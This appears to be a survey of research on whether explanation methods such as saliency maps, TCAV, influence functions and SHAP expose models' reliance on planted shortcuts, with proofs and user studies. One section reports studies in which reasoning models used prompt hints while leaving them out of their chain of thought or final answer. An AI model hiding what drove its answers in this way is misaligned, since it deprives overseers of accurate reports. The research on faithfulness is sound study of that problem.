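The heatmaps of spurious models matched the ideal explanation moderately or well when the shortcut was a tag in the image, but hardly at all when it was a blurred background, even though the models relied on the blur. The knee and dog tasks showed the same pattern, with known-signal scores of 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. However, an appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on blurred hand X-rays, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The weak result for blur is therefore less certain than the main figures suggest.

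The scores for the tag are also less impressive next to those of normal models, which ignored the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared these models' heatmaps of tagged images with the ideal explanation. The similarity should have been low, but it was between 0.41 and 0.81. For the gradient on dog pictures, it was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the models that did use the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted in such a picture would have learned little about whether the model relied on it.

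Guided backpropagation has the best known-signal scores for the tag, but its cause-for-concern and false-alarm scores are also high. Its heatmaps seem to look much alike regardless of the model. Adebayo and colleagues mention earlier work showing that such methods can be insensitive to the parameters in a network's later layers, which would explain the similarity.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert a developer to an unknown tag. The cause-for-concern scores support this for guided backpropagation. For the other three methods, the scores are between 0.32 and 0.42 across the tasks, which is only weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb. So with these methods, the heatmaps of ordinary images differed between spurious and normal models. None of the measures covers how much the heatmaps of two normal models differ from each other, so we can't tell whether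 a difference of that size is meaningful.

### Concepts and training examples

For concept tests, the researchers used TCAV, which takes the direction v for a concept from the weights of a linear classifier trained on one layer's activations. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is

∇f_k(h) · v

where h is the layer's activations for an image and f_k(h) is the score for class k. If the gradient is (3, 2) and the direction for "tag" is (1, 0), the sensitivity is 3, so moving the activations towards "tag" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive.

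For the hand X-rays, the concepts were the planted cues and the regions that a radiologist examines, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The researchers repeated the procedure 100 times and used a statistical test to compare the results for spurious and normal models. When they included the cue as a concept, the test detected reliance on tags and stripes but not on blur. When they used only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference for any cue. That result would give a developer no reason to suspect a tag, although it doesn't prove that the scores were the same. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

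A method called ACE cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as concepts, so nobody has to name the concepts in advance. When the researchers tested it, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

To rank training examples, they used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more. For a test image x_t and a training image x_i, the estimate is

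influence = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

The two gradients measure how each image's loss changes with the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes that loss's curvature. Computing influence for a large network takes a lot of computation and can be inaccurate, so the researchers trained a linear model to imitate each network and computed influence for the linear model instead. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs.

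The X-ray rule 2c + 3t shows why the choice of test image matters. As in the fine-tuning example, an untagged test scan gives a gradient of 0 for the tag's weight. If we ignore how H mixes the weights, the tag's weight adds nothing to the influence of any training scan. For a tagged test scan it can add a lot, and tagged training scans may rank highest.

That is roughly what happened in the experiments. For test images that contained a cue, the rankings for spurious models had more training images with the same cue near the top. A common sign of a good ranking is that the top images belong to the same class as the test image. The share that did was also higher for spurious models, because the cue appeared in only one class. A developer who checked only the classes would have trusted the spurious models more.

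So for all three families, a developer had to know which cue to look for. Adebayo and colleagues' user study, in which only some participants knew about the possible cues, suggested the same.

### Making sure that the model needs the cue

The known-signal measure assumes that a correct explanation would highlight only the cue, which a high spurious score doesn't guarantee. Adding a tag to any scan raises the output of the rule 2c + 3t to at least 3, above its threshold of 2.5, so the rule has a spurious score of 1. But on a tagged scan with cloudiness 0.9, the lungs contribute 1.8 of the total output of 4.8. An accurate heatmap would highlight both the tag and the lungs, and the known-signal measure would penalise it for including the lungs.

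Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in earlier planted experiments. One used pictures of dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly predicted the animal, and treated the background alone as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it could classify the pictures accurately from the animal alone or the background alone. They raised a similar objection to the benchmark in Yang's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), which found that some attribution methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features.

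The experimenters made the original features useless by taking photographs of two similar bird species and replacing the labels with random ones. They then added a cue, such as a watermark, to every picture with a positive label. The birds no longer predicted the label, so no model could expect to do better than 50% without the cue. A model that guessed on 200 test pictures would get at least 190 right less than once in 10⁴³ attempts, so any model that reached 95% must have been using the cue.

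They also allowed for models that use the absence of a cue. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A model could recognise negative pictures by the empty space at the top, so a correct heatmap might highlight that space. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted every region that any of the cues could affect. If F is this region and sᵢ is the attribution score of pixel i, they measured

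attribution share = Σᵢ∈F |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|

For a nearly perfect model, the share should be close to 1.

In one experiment, 100 models were trained with five kinds of cue: watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes of brightness or hue. For the roughly 70 models that passed 95% accuracy, none of the five attribution methods consistently gave the cue close to 100% of the attribution. SHAP did best, giving the cue 69% on average when it covered 40% of the picture, where random scores would have given it about 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so an explanation of a negative prediction could be especially misleading.

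The researchers also tested cases where the birds are partly useful, by keeping each original label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which credit a feature with its average gain over the different orders in which features can be added. If r is 70% and the model is perfect, adding the cue raises accuracy from 50% to 100% when it comes first, and from at most 70% to 100% when it comes after the bird. The cue's average gain is therefore at least 40 of the 50 points, so its share should be at least 80%. In general, its share should be at least 1.5 − r. Among 120 models, SHAP clearly followed the expected decline only for watermarks, and the gradient stayed within the expected range only for watermarks in pictures that had one.

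Random labels make it more certain which feature a model uses, but they also make the task less realistic. A real pneumonia model usually learns from both the tag and the lungs, while these bird models had only the planted feature to learn. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before examining a real model, developers train one that has to use a known feature and check that their explanation method highlights it. This is a sensible precaution because it would show that a method is unsuitable before anyone relied on it.

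### Planted words

Planted cues are easier to define in text, because a cue can be a single word. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Their models predicted the labels correctly more than 97% of the time. The models used attention, which gives each word a weight when combining them into a summary of the review. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention in the first model, so attention was nearly useless for finding the only words that predicted the label. One likely reason is that the network mixed information from neighbouring words before it assigned the weights, so attention to "beer" could also pick up the "the" in front of it.

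Zhou and colleagues had better results with rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. These models selected almost exactly the articles. But when only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label, some of the models also selected articles from the other half, which would mislead a reader about what the classifier used.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted cues without removing the original task. They added synthetic examples to three datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments, making each 20% larger. The cues were invented tokens (words or pieces of words) absent from the original texts. In the simplest case, one token determined the label. In another, a token determined the label only if a second token was also present. In a third, the order of two tokens determined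 the label.

Two models were tested on purely synthetic texts to see whether they relied on the cue. The model trained with the synthetic examples classified at least 99.7% of these texts correctly. The model trained on the original data got 50%, so nothing in the texts other than the cue predicted the label. Both models did about equally well on the original test sets.

The researchers then measured precision, the share of the top k tokens that belonged to the cue, where k is the number of tokens in the cue. The results depended heavily on the network. For BERT, a pretrained transformer, ranking tokens by the length of their gradient vectors gave a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and cue, and 0.87 in the worst. For an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in sequence, the same method had a precision of only about 0.5 on all the two-token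 cues, usually ranking one cue token at the top and the other much lower. Multiplying the gradient by the input worked well on the LSTM, at least for single-token cues, but badly on BERT.

Small choices within a method mattered as much. Each token has a gradient with many components, which researchers must reduce to one score. If the components are 3 and −3, their mean is 0 but the vector's length is about 4.2, so taking the mean can make an important token seem irrelevant. For BERT, switching from length to mean lowered precision from 0.87–1 to 0.34–0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this explains a poor result in another experiment with planted shortcuts, where researchers used the mean and found single-token shortcuts only 12–13% of the time.

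Integrated gradients was similarly sensitive to its starting point. On one film-review dataset, its precision for single tokens in BERT was 0.29 when it started from zeros and 0.71 from BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word. These results come from one training run per setting, so small differences between methods may not be reliable. The gap between length and mean is much more likely to be reliable, because it appeared for BERT on every dataset and cue.

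Without planted cues, a developer would have had trouble choosing among these settings. For one film review, one of four common methods gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, another gave it a middling score, and the other two gave it the lowest. All of these results can look plausible to someone who doesn't know what the model uses.

### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) disputed Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion about unknown cues and trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it was spurious, rather than measuring how similar two explanations are.

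For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, and its accuracy on explanations from the other 30 is the explainer divergence score. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, which suggests that the explanations contain no usable information about the shortcut.

In theory, the classifier's loss measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are. The lowest possible loss is 0 bits if the sets never overlap and 1 bit if they are identical. Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead because their classifiers were rarely good enough for the loss to be a reliable estimate.

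They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in two collections of computer-generated pictures, dSprites and 3dshapes. For the explanations, they used integrated gradients, a method that ranks training examples, and a method that extracts concepts from activations. The scores for the square were:

| Explanation | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, unrelated pictures | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, unrelated pictures |
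|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Training examples | 88.7% | 86.0% | 67.5% | 61.5% |
| Concepts | 71.5% | 57.8% | 59.5% | 56.2% |

The unrelated pictures neither contained the square nor belonged to the class it accompanied. The classifier could still identify every spurious model in 3dshapes from their heatmaps, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the heatmaps that a person could use. Heatmaps also revealed reliance on noise, with an overall score of 98.7% for 3dshapes and 71.7% for dSprites.

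The two groups disagree largely because an average similarity and a classifier's accuracy measure different things. Suppose heatmaps have 1,000 pixels, of which 300 vary at random between training runs, and relying on a tag always changes one other pixel in the same way. The heatmaps of a spurious and a normal model are then almost as similar as those of two normal models, so the shortcut barely affects the similarity score. But a classifier with enough examples can learn to use that one pixel to tell spurious models from normal ones every time.

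Cardozo and colleagues showed the weakness of similarity scores with made-up heatmaps. One set highlighted the planted stripe exactly as an ideal method would, and another was pure noise. The known-signal measure gave the ideal heatmaps 1.000 and the noise 0.965, while the explainer divergence scores were 82.3% and 51.2%. SSIM is therefore a poor way to judge heatmaps, at least for pictures like these, and some of Adebayo and colleagues' numbers may be weak evidence of whether a method works.

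Their practical conclusion is harder to refute. Cardozo and colleagues trained their classifier on 140 models already labeled spurious or normal, and the same kind of cue appeared in training and testing. A developer who receives one pneumonia model has no such collection, and building one would require knowing which cue to plant. A stricter test would train the classifier on models that use squares and stripes and test it on models that use noise. The published results show that explanations can contain traces of a shortcut, but a person looking for an unknown shortcut may still have no way to interpret them.

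### How planted cues differ from natural ones

Planted cues are usually simpler than the shortcuts that models pick up by accident. In these experiments the cue often predicts the label perfectly, always appears in a known form, and is the only shortcut researchers look for. Natural shortcuts may be only partly reliable, or tied to features that matter to the task. In the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, for instance, asthma was a real fact about the patient's health, so a heatmap could not have exposed the problem by highlighting something outside the body.

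This matters more when a method succeeds than when it fails. Missing a cue that a model relies on completely gives little reason to trust the method with a subtler one, but a method that finds an invented token in a film review may still miss a natural shortcut made of several ordinary words. Bastings and colleagues chose two-token cues partly for this reason. They cite film-review classifiers that learned to ignore most of a review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", where neither number is enough without the other words.

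*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested a harder case. It planted cues in synthetic and real images and made examples without the usual cue very rare in both the training and validation data. The study then tested whether SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, could identify the images that contained the cue. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the imbalance was severe. Those conditions are likely in medicine, where data are scarce and a hospital may have only a handful of scans that break the correlation.

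### Hints in a prompt

Researchers use a similar design for language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but they put the cue in the prompt instead of the training data. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, and keep the cases in which the hint makes the model switch to the hinted answer. They then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If it doesn't, it has left out something that affected the answer.

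In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 with six kinds of hint. Some hints pointed to the right answer and others to a wrong one. When Claude used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for R1. In many settings the rate was below 20%.

These rates depend on how researchers decide that a hint changed an answer. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so some switches to the hinted answer happen by chance. Suppose 100 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 25 of them. If 20 of the other 75 switches would have happened anyway, the rate among answers the hint changed is 25 out of 80, or about 31%. The rate also can't be measured for a model that ignores hints.

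Later studies found higher rates and large differences between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among answers influenced by a hint, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The DeepSeek figure falls to 74.6% if each kind of hint counts equally, because the hints that changed the most answers were also ones the model usually mentioned.

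The average rate differed greatly by the kind of hint. It was 34.2% for hints that pressured a model to be consistent with an earlier answer and 73.8% for hints about how a grader would mark the question. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest rate of any model for grader hints, at 96.4%, and the lowest for hints that appealed to a user's opinion, at 24.2%. A single average is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave with a new kind of cue. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the way a cue reaches the model also matters.

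R1's reasoning acknowledged hints an average of 39% of the time in the 2025 study and 66.6% in *Lie to Me*. The studies used different questions, hints and judges, so their figures can't be used to show that newer models disclose their reasons more often. In *Lie to Me*, another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint, and using a different judge changed the rates.

It also matters which text people read. Many reasoning models produce a long stretch of thinking followed by a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced, again from 12 open-weight models. The model mentioned the hint only in its thinking in 55.4% of cases, only in its final answer in 0.5%, in both in 32.3%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the final answers would therefore have seen the hint mentioned in about a third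 of cases, compared with nearly nine out of ten for someone who read the thinking.

Some researchers object that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to examine option A first, and the model might then find a sound argument for A and answer on that basis. The written argument would not fully explain why the model chose A, but it could still describe a computation that the answer depended on. Counting how often models mention the hint doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the model invented the argument to fit the hint. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to alter the written argument and see whether the answer changed.

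Questions also rarely contain hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. In one part, the researchers searched models' solutions for plainly illogical steps presented as sound. They then gave each model its solutions in a fresh conversation and asked it to identify illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its solutions that human checkers had confirmed as illogical, which the researchers took as a sign that stronger models are aware of such errors. But it also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, so it would probably have flagged most of the 13 even if it could not tell good steps from bad ones. DeepSeek R1 was more selective, flagging 34 of 170 other solutions, but it had only two confirmed cases to find.

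## What has been proved about feature attribution

The poor results with planted shortcuts could have come from rough approximations or badly chosen settings, which better software might fix. The results in this section hold even for exactly computed scores.

### SHAP and integrated gradients

To write SHAP's averaging over orders as a formula, let v(S) be the average output when the inputs in a set S keep their actual values and the others take values from reference data. For a model with d inputs, the score of input j is

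φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out j. The last bracket is the change that input j makes when it joins S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

For integrated gradients, let x′ be the baseline, meaning the point from which the path to the input x starts:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

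As α goes from 0 to 1, the path runs in a straight line from x′ to x.

The earlier network 3t + 2 · ReLU(c − t) shows how SHAP and integrated gradients can differ. A tagged scan with cloudiness 0.9 scores 3, and an untagged scan with clear lungs, used as the baseline, scores 0. Adding cloudiness before the tag raises the output by 1.8, while adding it after the tag changes nothing. SHAP averages these two effects, so it gives cloudiness 0.9 and the tag 2.1. On the straight line between the two scans, t is never smaller than c, so the ReLU term stays at 0 and integrated gradients gives cloudiness 0 and the tag 3. Both calculations are correct. They differ because SHAP uses the output for an untagged scan with cloudy lungs, which is not on the straight line.

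Both methods are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value, here 3. They are also linear in the model, so if a model is the sum of two others, each input's score is the sum of its scores in those two. In an additive model such as 2c + 3t, both methods give each input a score equal to the change in its own term.

### Inputs that cancel noise

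Even a correct score can make a sound model look spurious. Suppose that a scan's label z is 1 for pneumonia and −1 for healthy, and that the scanner's exposure adds random noise n, which is independent of z. A model receives the brightness of the lungs, x₁ = z + n, and the brightness of an empty corner of the image, x₂ = n. The perfect model subtracts the corner from the lungs:

x₁ − x₂ = (z + n) − n = z

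The corner alone predicts nothing about the diagnosis. If n follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a model that uses only the lungs is right about 84% of the time, and adding the corner raises this to 100%.

For a pneumonia patient with n = −1, the lung input is 0, the corner input is −1, and the model correctly outputs 1. Both inputs average 0, so SHAP and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 each assign 0 to the lungs and 1 to the corner. An auditor would see a heatmap that highlights only an empty corner, much like the heatmap of a model that relies on a hospital tag.

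An input like the corner is called a suppressor variable. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) used small examples of this kind to show that the weights of linear models can mislead. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) worked out what popular explanation methods do in the more general case where the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. If the noise has standard deviation s₁ in the informative input and s₂ in the suppressor, with correlation k, the best linear model gives the suppressor −k · s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative input. With k = 0.8, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude, so looking only at the top-ranked inputs doesn't exclude it.

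Gradients, SHAP, integrated gradients and several other methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score. The methods that gave it zero used the correlations in the training data as well as the model. Haufe and colleagues proposed the simplest of these in 2014. It scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the scanner example, the output is z, so the lungs score 1 (the variance of z) and the corner scores 0. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, uses this method to interpret models that predict behaviour from connections between brain regions.

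In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model may still use age to adjust the reading. They conclude that experts can't accept or reject a model just by checking whether the highlighted inputs look relevant. The same applies to race or gender, because a high score for either may mean the model is removing its influence from another input.

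One proposed rule is that a feature attribution method should mark an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the label. This is too strict for some tasks. In a two-input XOR task, for example, both inputs would count as unimportant, even though together they determine the label.

A score of zero can also hide a model's dependence on an input. If a new scanner crops its images so that the corner is always 0, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 84%, even though the corner has no correlation with the label and so isn't a shortcut. An auditor who finds a suspicious highlight can check whether that input predicts the label in the training data. If it doesn't, the model may be using it to cancel noise.

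### The impossibility theorem

With suppressors, the scores are accurate but easy to misread. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that the scores don't contain the answers to some other questions.

The questions concern what a model does when an input changes slightly. An auditor might ask whether the output stays the same when a feature that should be irrelevant changes. A rejected loan applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would help. Someone uses the attribution scores to answer yes or no, possibly with some randomness.

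The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity is needed only for additive models.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine different behaviour near the input with the same values elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- The baseline, or at least some of the reference data, lies outside the small range of changes that the question is about.

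The theorem shows that the lowest chance of a correct yes across a class of models, plus the lowest chance of a correct no, is at most 1. Someone who ignored the scores and answered yes with probability p would get p + (1 − p) = 1. This is what "no better than random guessing" means here. Because the theorem describes the worst case over a class of models, it doesn't imply that attribution does no better than chance on a typical trained network.

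Three simple models, each a function of cloudiness c, show why the theorem holds. The first rises to 1 by c = 0.4 and then stays flat. The second is 2c. The third rises to 1.6 at c = 0.4 and then falls steeply.

| Behaviour near 0.5 | Output at 0 | Output at 0.45 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.55 | Integrated gradients score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
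| Falling | 0 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

For a patient with cloudiness 0.5, cloudiness gets the same score in all three models, because completeness makes the score depend only on the outputs at 0 and 0.5. No rule for interpreting the score can therefore distinguish the models. Adding other inputs wouldn't help if each contributed a separate term, because linearity keeps those terms from affecting the score for cloudiness.

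SHAP has the same problem. Suppose that the reference data consist of two patients, with cloudiness 0 and 1, and that each model's curve bends so that its output is 2 at cloudiness 1. The average output is then 1 for every model, so SHAP gives cloudiness a score of 0 in each, even though two of the models respond to small changes in it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In the table, two more runs, at 0.45 and 0.55, are enough to distinguish the models. More complicated models may need many more runs.

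### True to the model or true to the data

The proof applies to SHAP in its usual form, in which the inputs outside S take values from the reference data regardless of the inputs in S. It does not cover conditional SHAP, which uses only values that are likely given the inputs in S. The two versions divide credit differently among correlated inputs.

Suppose a hospital prints a code on exactly those scans that have a metal tag. Record each mark as 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and let half the scans have both, so that each averages 0. The model's output is simply the value for the tag, and it ignores the code. For a scan with both marks, the two versions calculate:

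| | v(neither known) | v(tag known) | v(code known) | v(both known) | Tag score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual SHAP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Conditional SHAP gives the code half the credit because the tag is always present when the code is.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call usual SHAP true to the model and conditional SHAP true to the data, and argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by each method's scores, and replaced up to ten inputs, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the usual SHAP ranking. That ranking is useful to an applicant who wants to change the bank's decision, but the experiment doesn't show that the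 changes would make the applicant more likely to repay.

Another experiment used data on 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The model trained on this data was a linear one that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the model had not picked.

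An auditor looking for shortcuts usually wants to know which inputs the model uses. Hospital tags are correlated with cloudy lungs, so conditional SHAP could give the tag a high score even if the model used only the lungs. But Chen and colleagues describe an audit use for this behavior: if developers have removed a sensitive attribute from a model's inputs, conditional SHAP can help reveal that the model still depends on it through correlated inputs.

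Usual SHAP has its own weakness, since it runs the model on impossible cases, such as a scan with a tag but no code. Suppose another training run produces a model that reads only the code. The two models agree on every real scan, but usual SHAP gives all the credit to the tag in the first model and to the code in the second. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim to have proved that ranking two such marks is no better than a coin flip, and they suggest averaging SHAP scores over several models. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but a hospital that uses one of the models still needs to know which mark that model reads, in case a scan has only one of them.

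Researchers disagree about which version of SHAP should be the default. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the usual version for almost every purpose, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for risk management. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both, including that conditional SHAP requires a further model of how the inputs relate to one another. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the scores to separate the model's effects from the dependence between inputs.

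Neither version removes the suppressor problem. For the patient with n = −1, a lung reading of 0 is equally likely with and without pneumonia. Conditional SHAP therefore attributes ½ to the lungs and ½ to the empty corner.

### What to specify for models that write text

A text-generating model complicates the choice because each token it generates becomes an input for the next one. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but its meaning comes from "black". The right attribution depends on whether someone wants to explain why the model predicted "noir" or where its meaning came from.

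*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes that every attribution come with a "contract" that specifies five things: the number being explained (such as a token's probability), what stays fixed, which part of the output is being explained, how the model generates text, and which inputs can receive credit.

Nguyen tested the effect of these choices by applying integrated gradients to a language model's answers to 120 short questions. When earlier tokens of the answer could receive credit, they got 29% on average, compared with 25% for the question. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from this that the question hardly mattered. When Nguyen held the earlier answer tokens fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.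 Explaining a token's probability instead of its log probability also changed the ranking, although the two always rise and fall together.

The fallacy could lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. If a summary contains an invented fact, high scores for the summary's earlier words suggest a problem with how the model continues its own text. They don't show which passage of the source document, if any, contributed to the error.

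The model in these tests was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can switch suddenly along the path that integrated gradients follows, causing a jump in the output that gradients don't capture. With 200 steps along the path, the scores did not account for a median of 47% of the change in output, or 17% when Nguyen kept the choice of subnetworks fixed. Integrated gradients was therefore not complete for this model, and Nguyen points out that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply.

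Still, for 91% of the answer tokens, removing input tokens in order of their scores did better than removing them in random order. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, even for models where the theorem applies, because the theorem is about small changes. Integrated gradients started from a baseline with every token blanked out, so it already measured something close to removal.

### Questions that attribution can answer

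A practitioner can sometimes avoid the theorem's assumptions. In a linear model, dividing an input's score by its distance from the baseline gives the input's weight, which determines the effect of any change to that input. Moving the baseline from 0 to 0.45 distinguishes the three models of cloudiness, whose scores become 0, 0.1 and −0.3. The baseline has to suit the question, and the usual ones, such as a black image or the average patient, are often far from the case someone wants to understand.

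Another reasonable objection is that trained networks may behave more regularly than the models in the proof. A practitioner who relies on that regularity needs evidence of it in the kind of network they use, and the false alarms measured in tests with planted shortcuts are a reason for caution.

Attribution works well for explaining the difference between two specific inputs. Suppose an auditor runs the network 3t + 2 · ReLU(c − t) on a tagged scan with cloudiness 0.9 and uses the same scan without its tag as the baseline. The lungs are identical in both, so they score 0, and the tag receives the entire difference, 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. SHAP and integrated gradients now agree, and the answer is correct, but the auditor could have found it by running the model on both scans and subtracting. The scores are more useful when there are thousands of features and no obvious one to test, because they can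 help the auditor decide which to erase first.

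## What people conclude from explanations

Even accurate attribution scores are useful only if people draw the right conclusions from them. Researchers have tested this by showing people a model that relies on a known shortcut, with and without explanations, and recording whether they still trust the model or follow its advice.

### Wolves and huskies

The best-known study of this kind is in the paper that introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions. For an image, LIME hides different regions, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The explanation shows the regions that contributed most to the prediction.

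In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

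| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since 13 more students mentioned the background after seeing them. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The students also never judged a classifier that didn't rely on a shortcut, so we don't know whether explanations would have made them distrust that too. The shortcut was also easy to spot, because both errors pointed to it and 12 students had thought of it before seeing the explanations.

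A larger experiment in the same paper used two classifiers trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first relied partly on message headers and authors' names. The researchers removed many of these words from the second classifier's training data. The first scored higher on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Online workers with no machine learning expertise then compared short lists of words each classifier had used. Most chose the second classifier, which did better on the web pages, whereas a developer who went by held-out accuracy would have chosen the first.

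In a follow-up, workers marked words that the worse classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. The three rounds took about 11 minutes and made the classifier much more accurate on the web pages. Words suit this kind of check because anyone can see that an author's name is irrelevant to a post's content. The workers in the first experiment also had a better classifier for comparison, which a developer who has trained only one model lacks.

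### Readers with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues ran a user study alongside their automated measures of how well explanations reveal planted shortcuts. They recruited 200 people and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group received a warning about possible spurious cues and the other did not. Participants assessed models that recognised dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw either the model's predictions alone or the predictions with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV concept scores or influential training examples. The median ratings were:

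| What participants saw | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only rating below the midpoint came from people who received the warning and saw TCAV scores for a spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject a spurious model.

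The explanations may still have had some effect. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 (undecided), compared with 4 (approval) from people who saw only its predictions. That difference might be enough to make a careful developer investigate further. But medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and a small change in the underlying ratings can shift the median by a full point.

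TCAV may have worked best with a warning because it scores each concept by name. Someone who suspects a tag can look up the score for "tag" instead of having to decide what the highlighted pixels in a heatmap represent.

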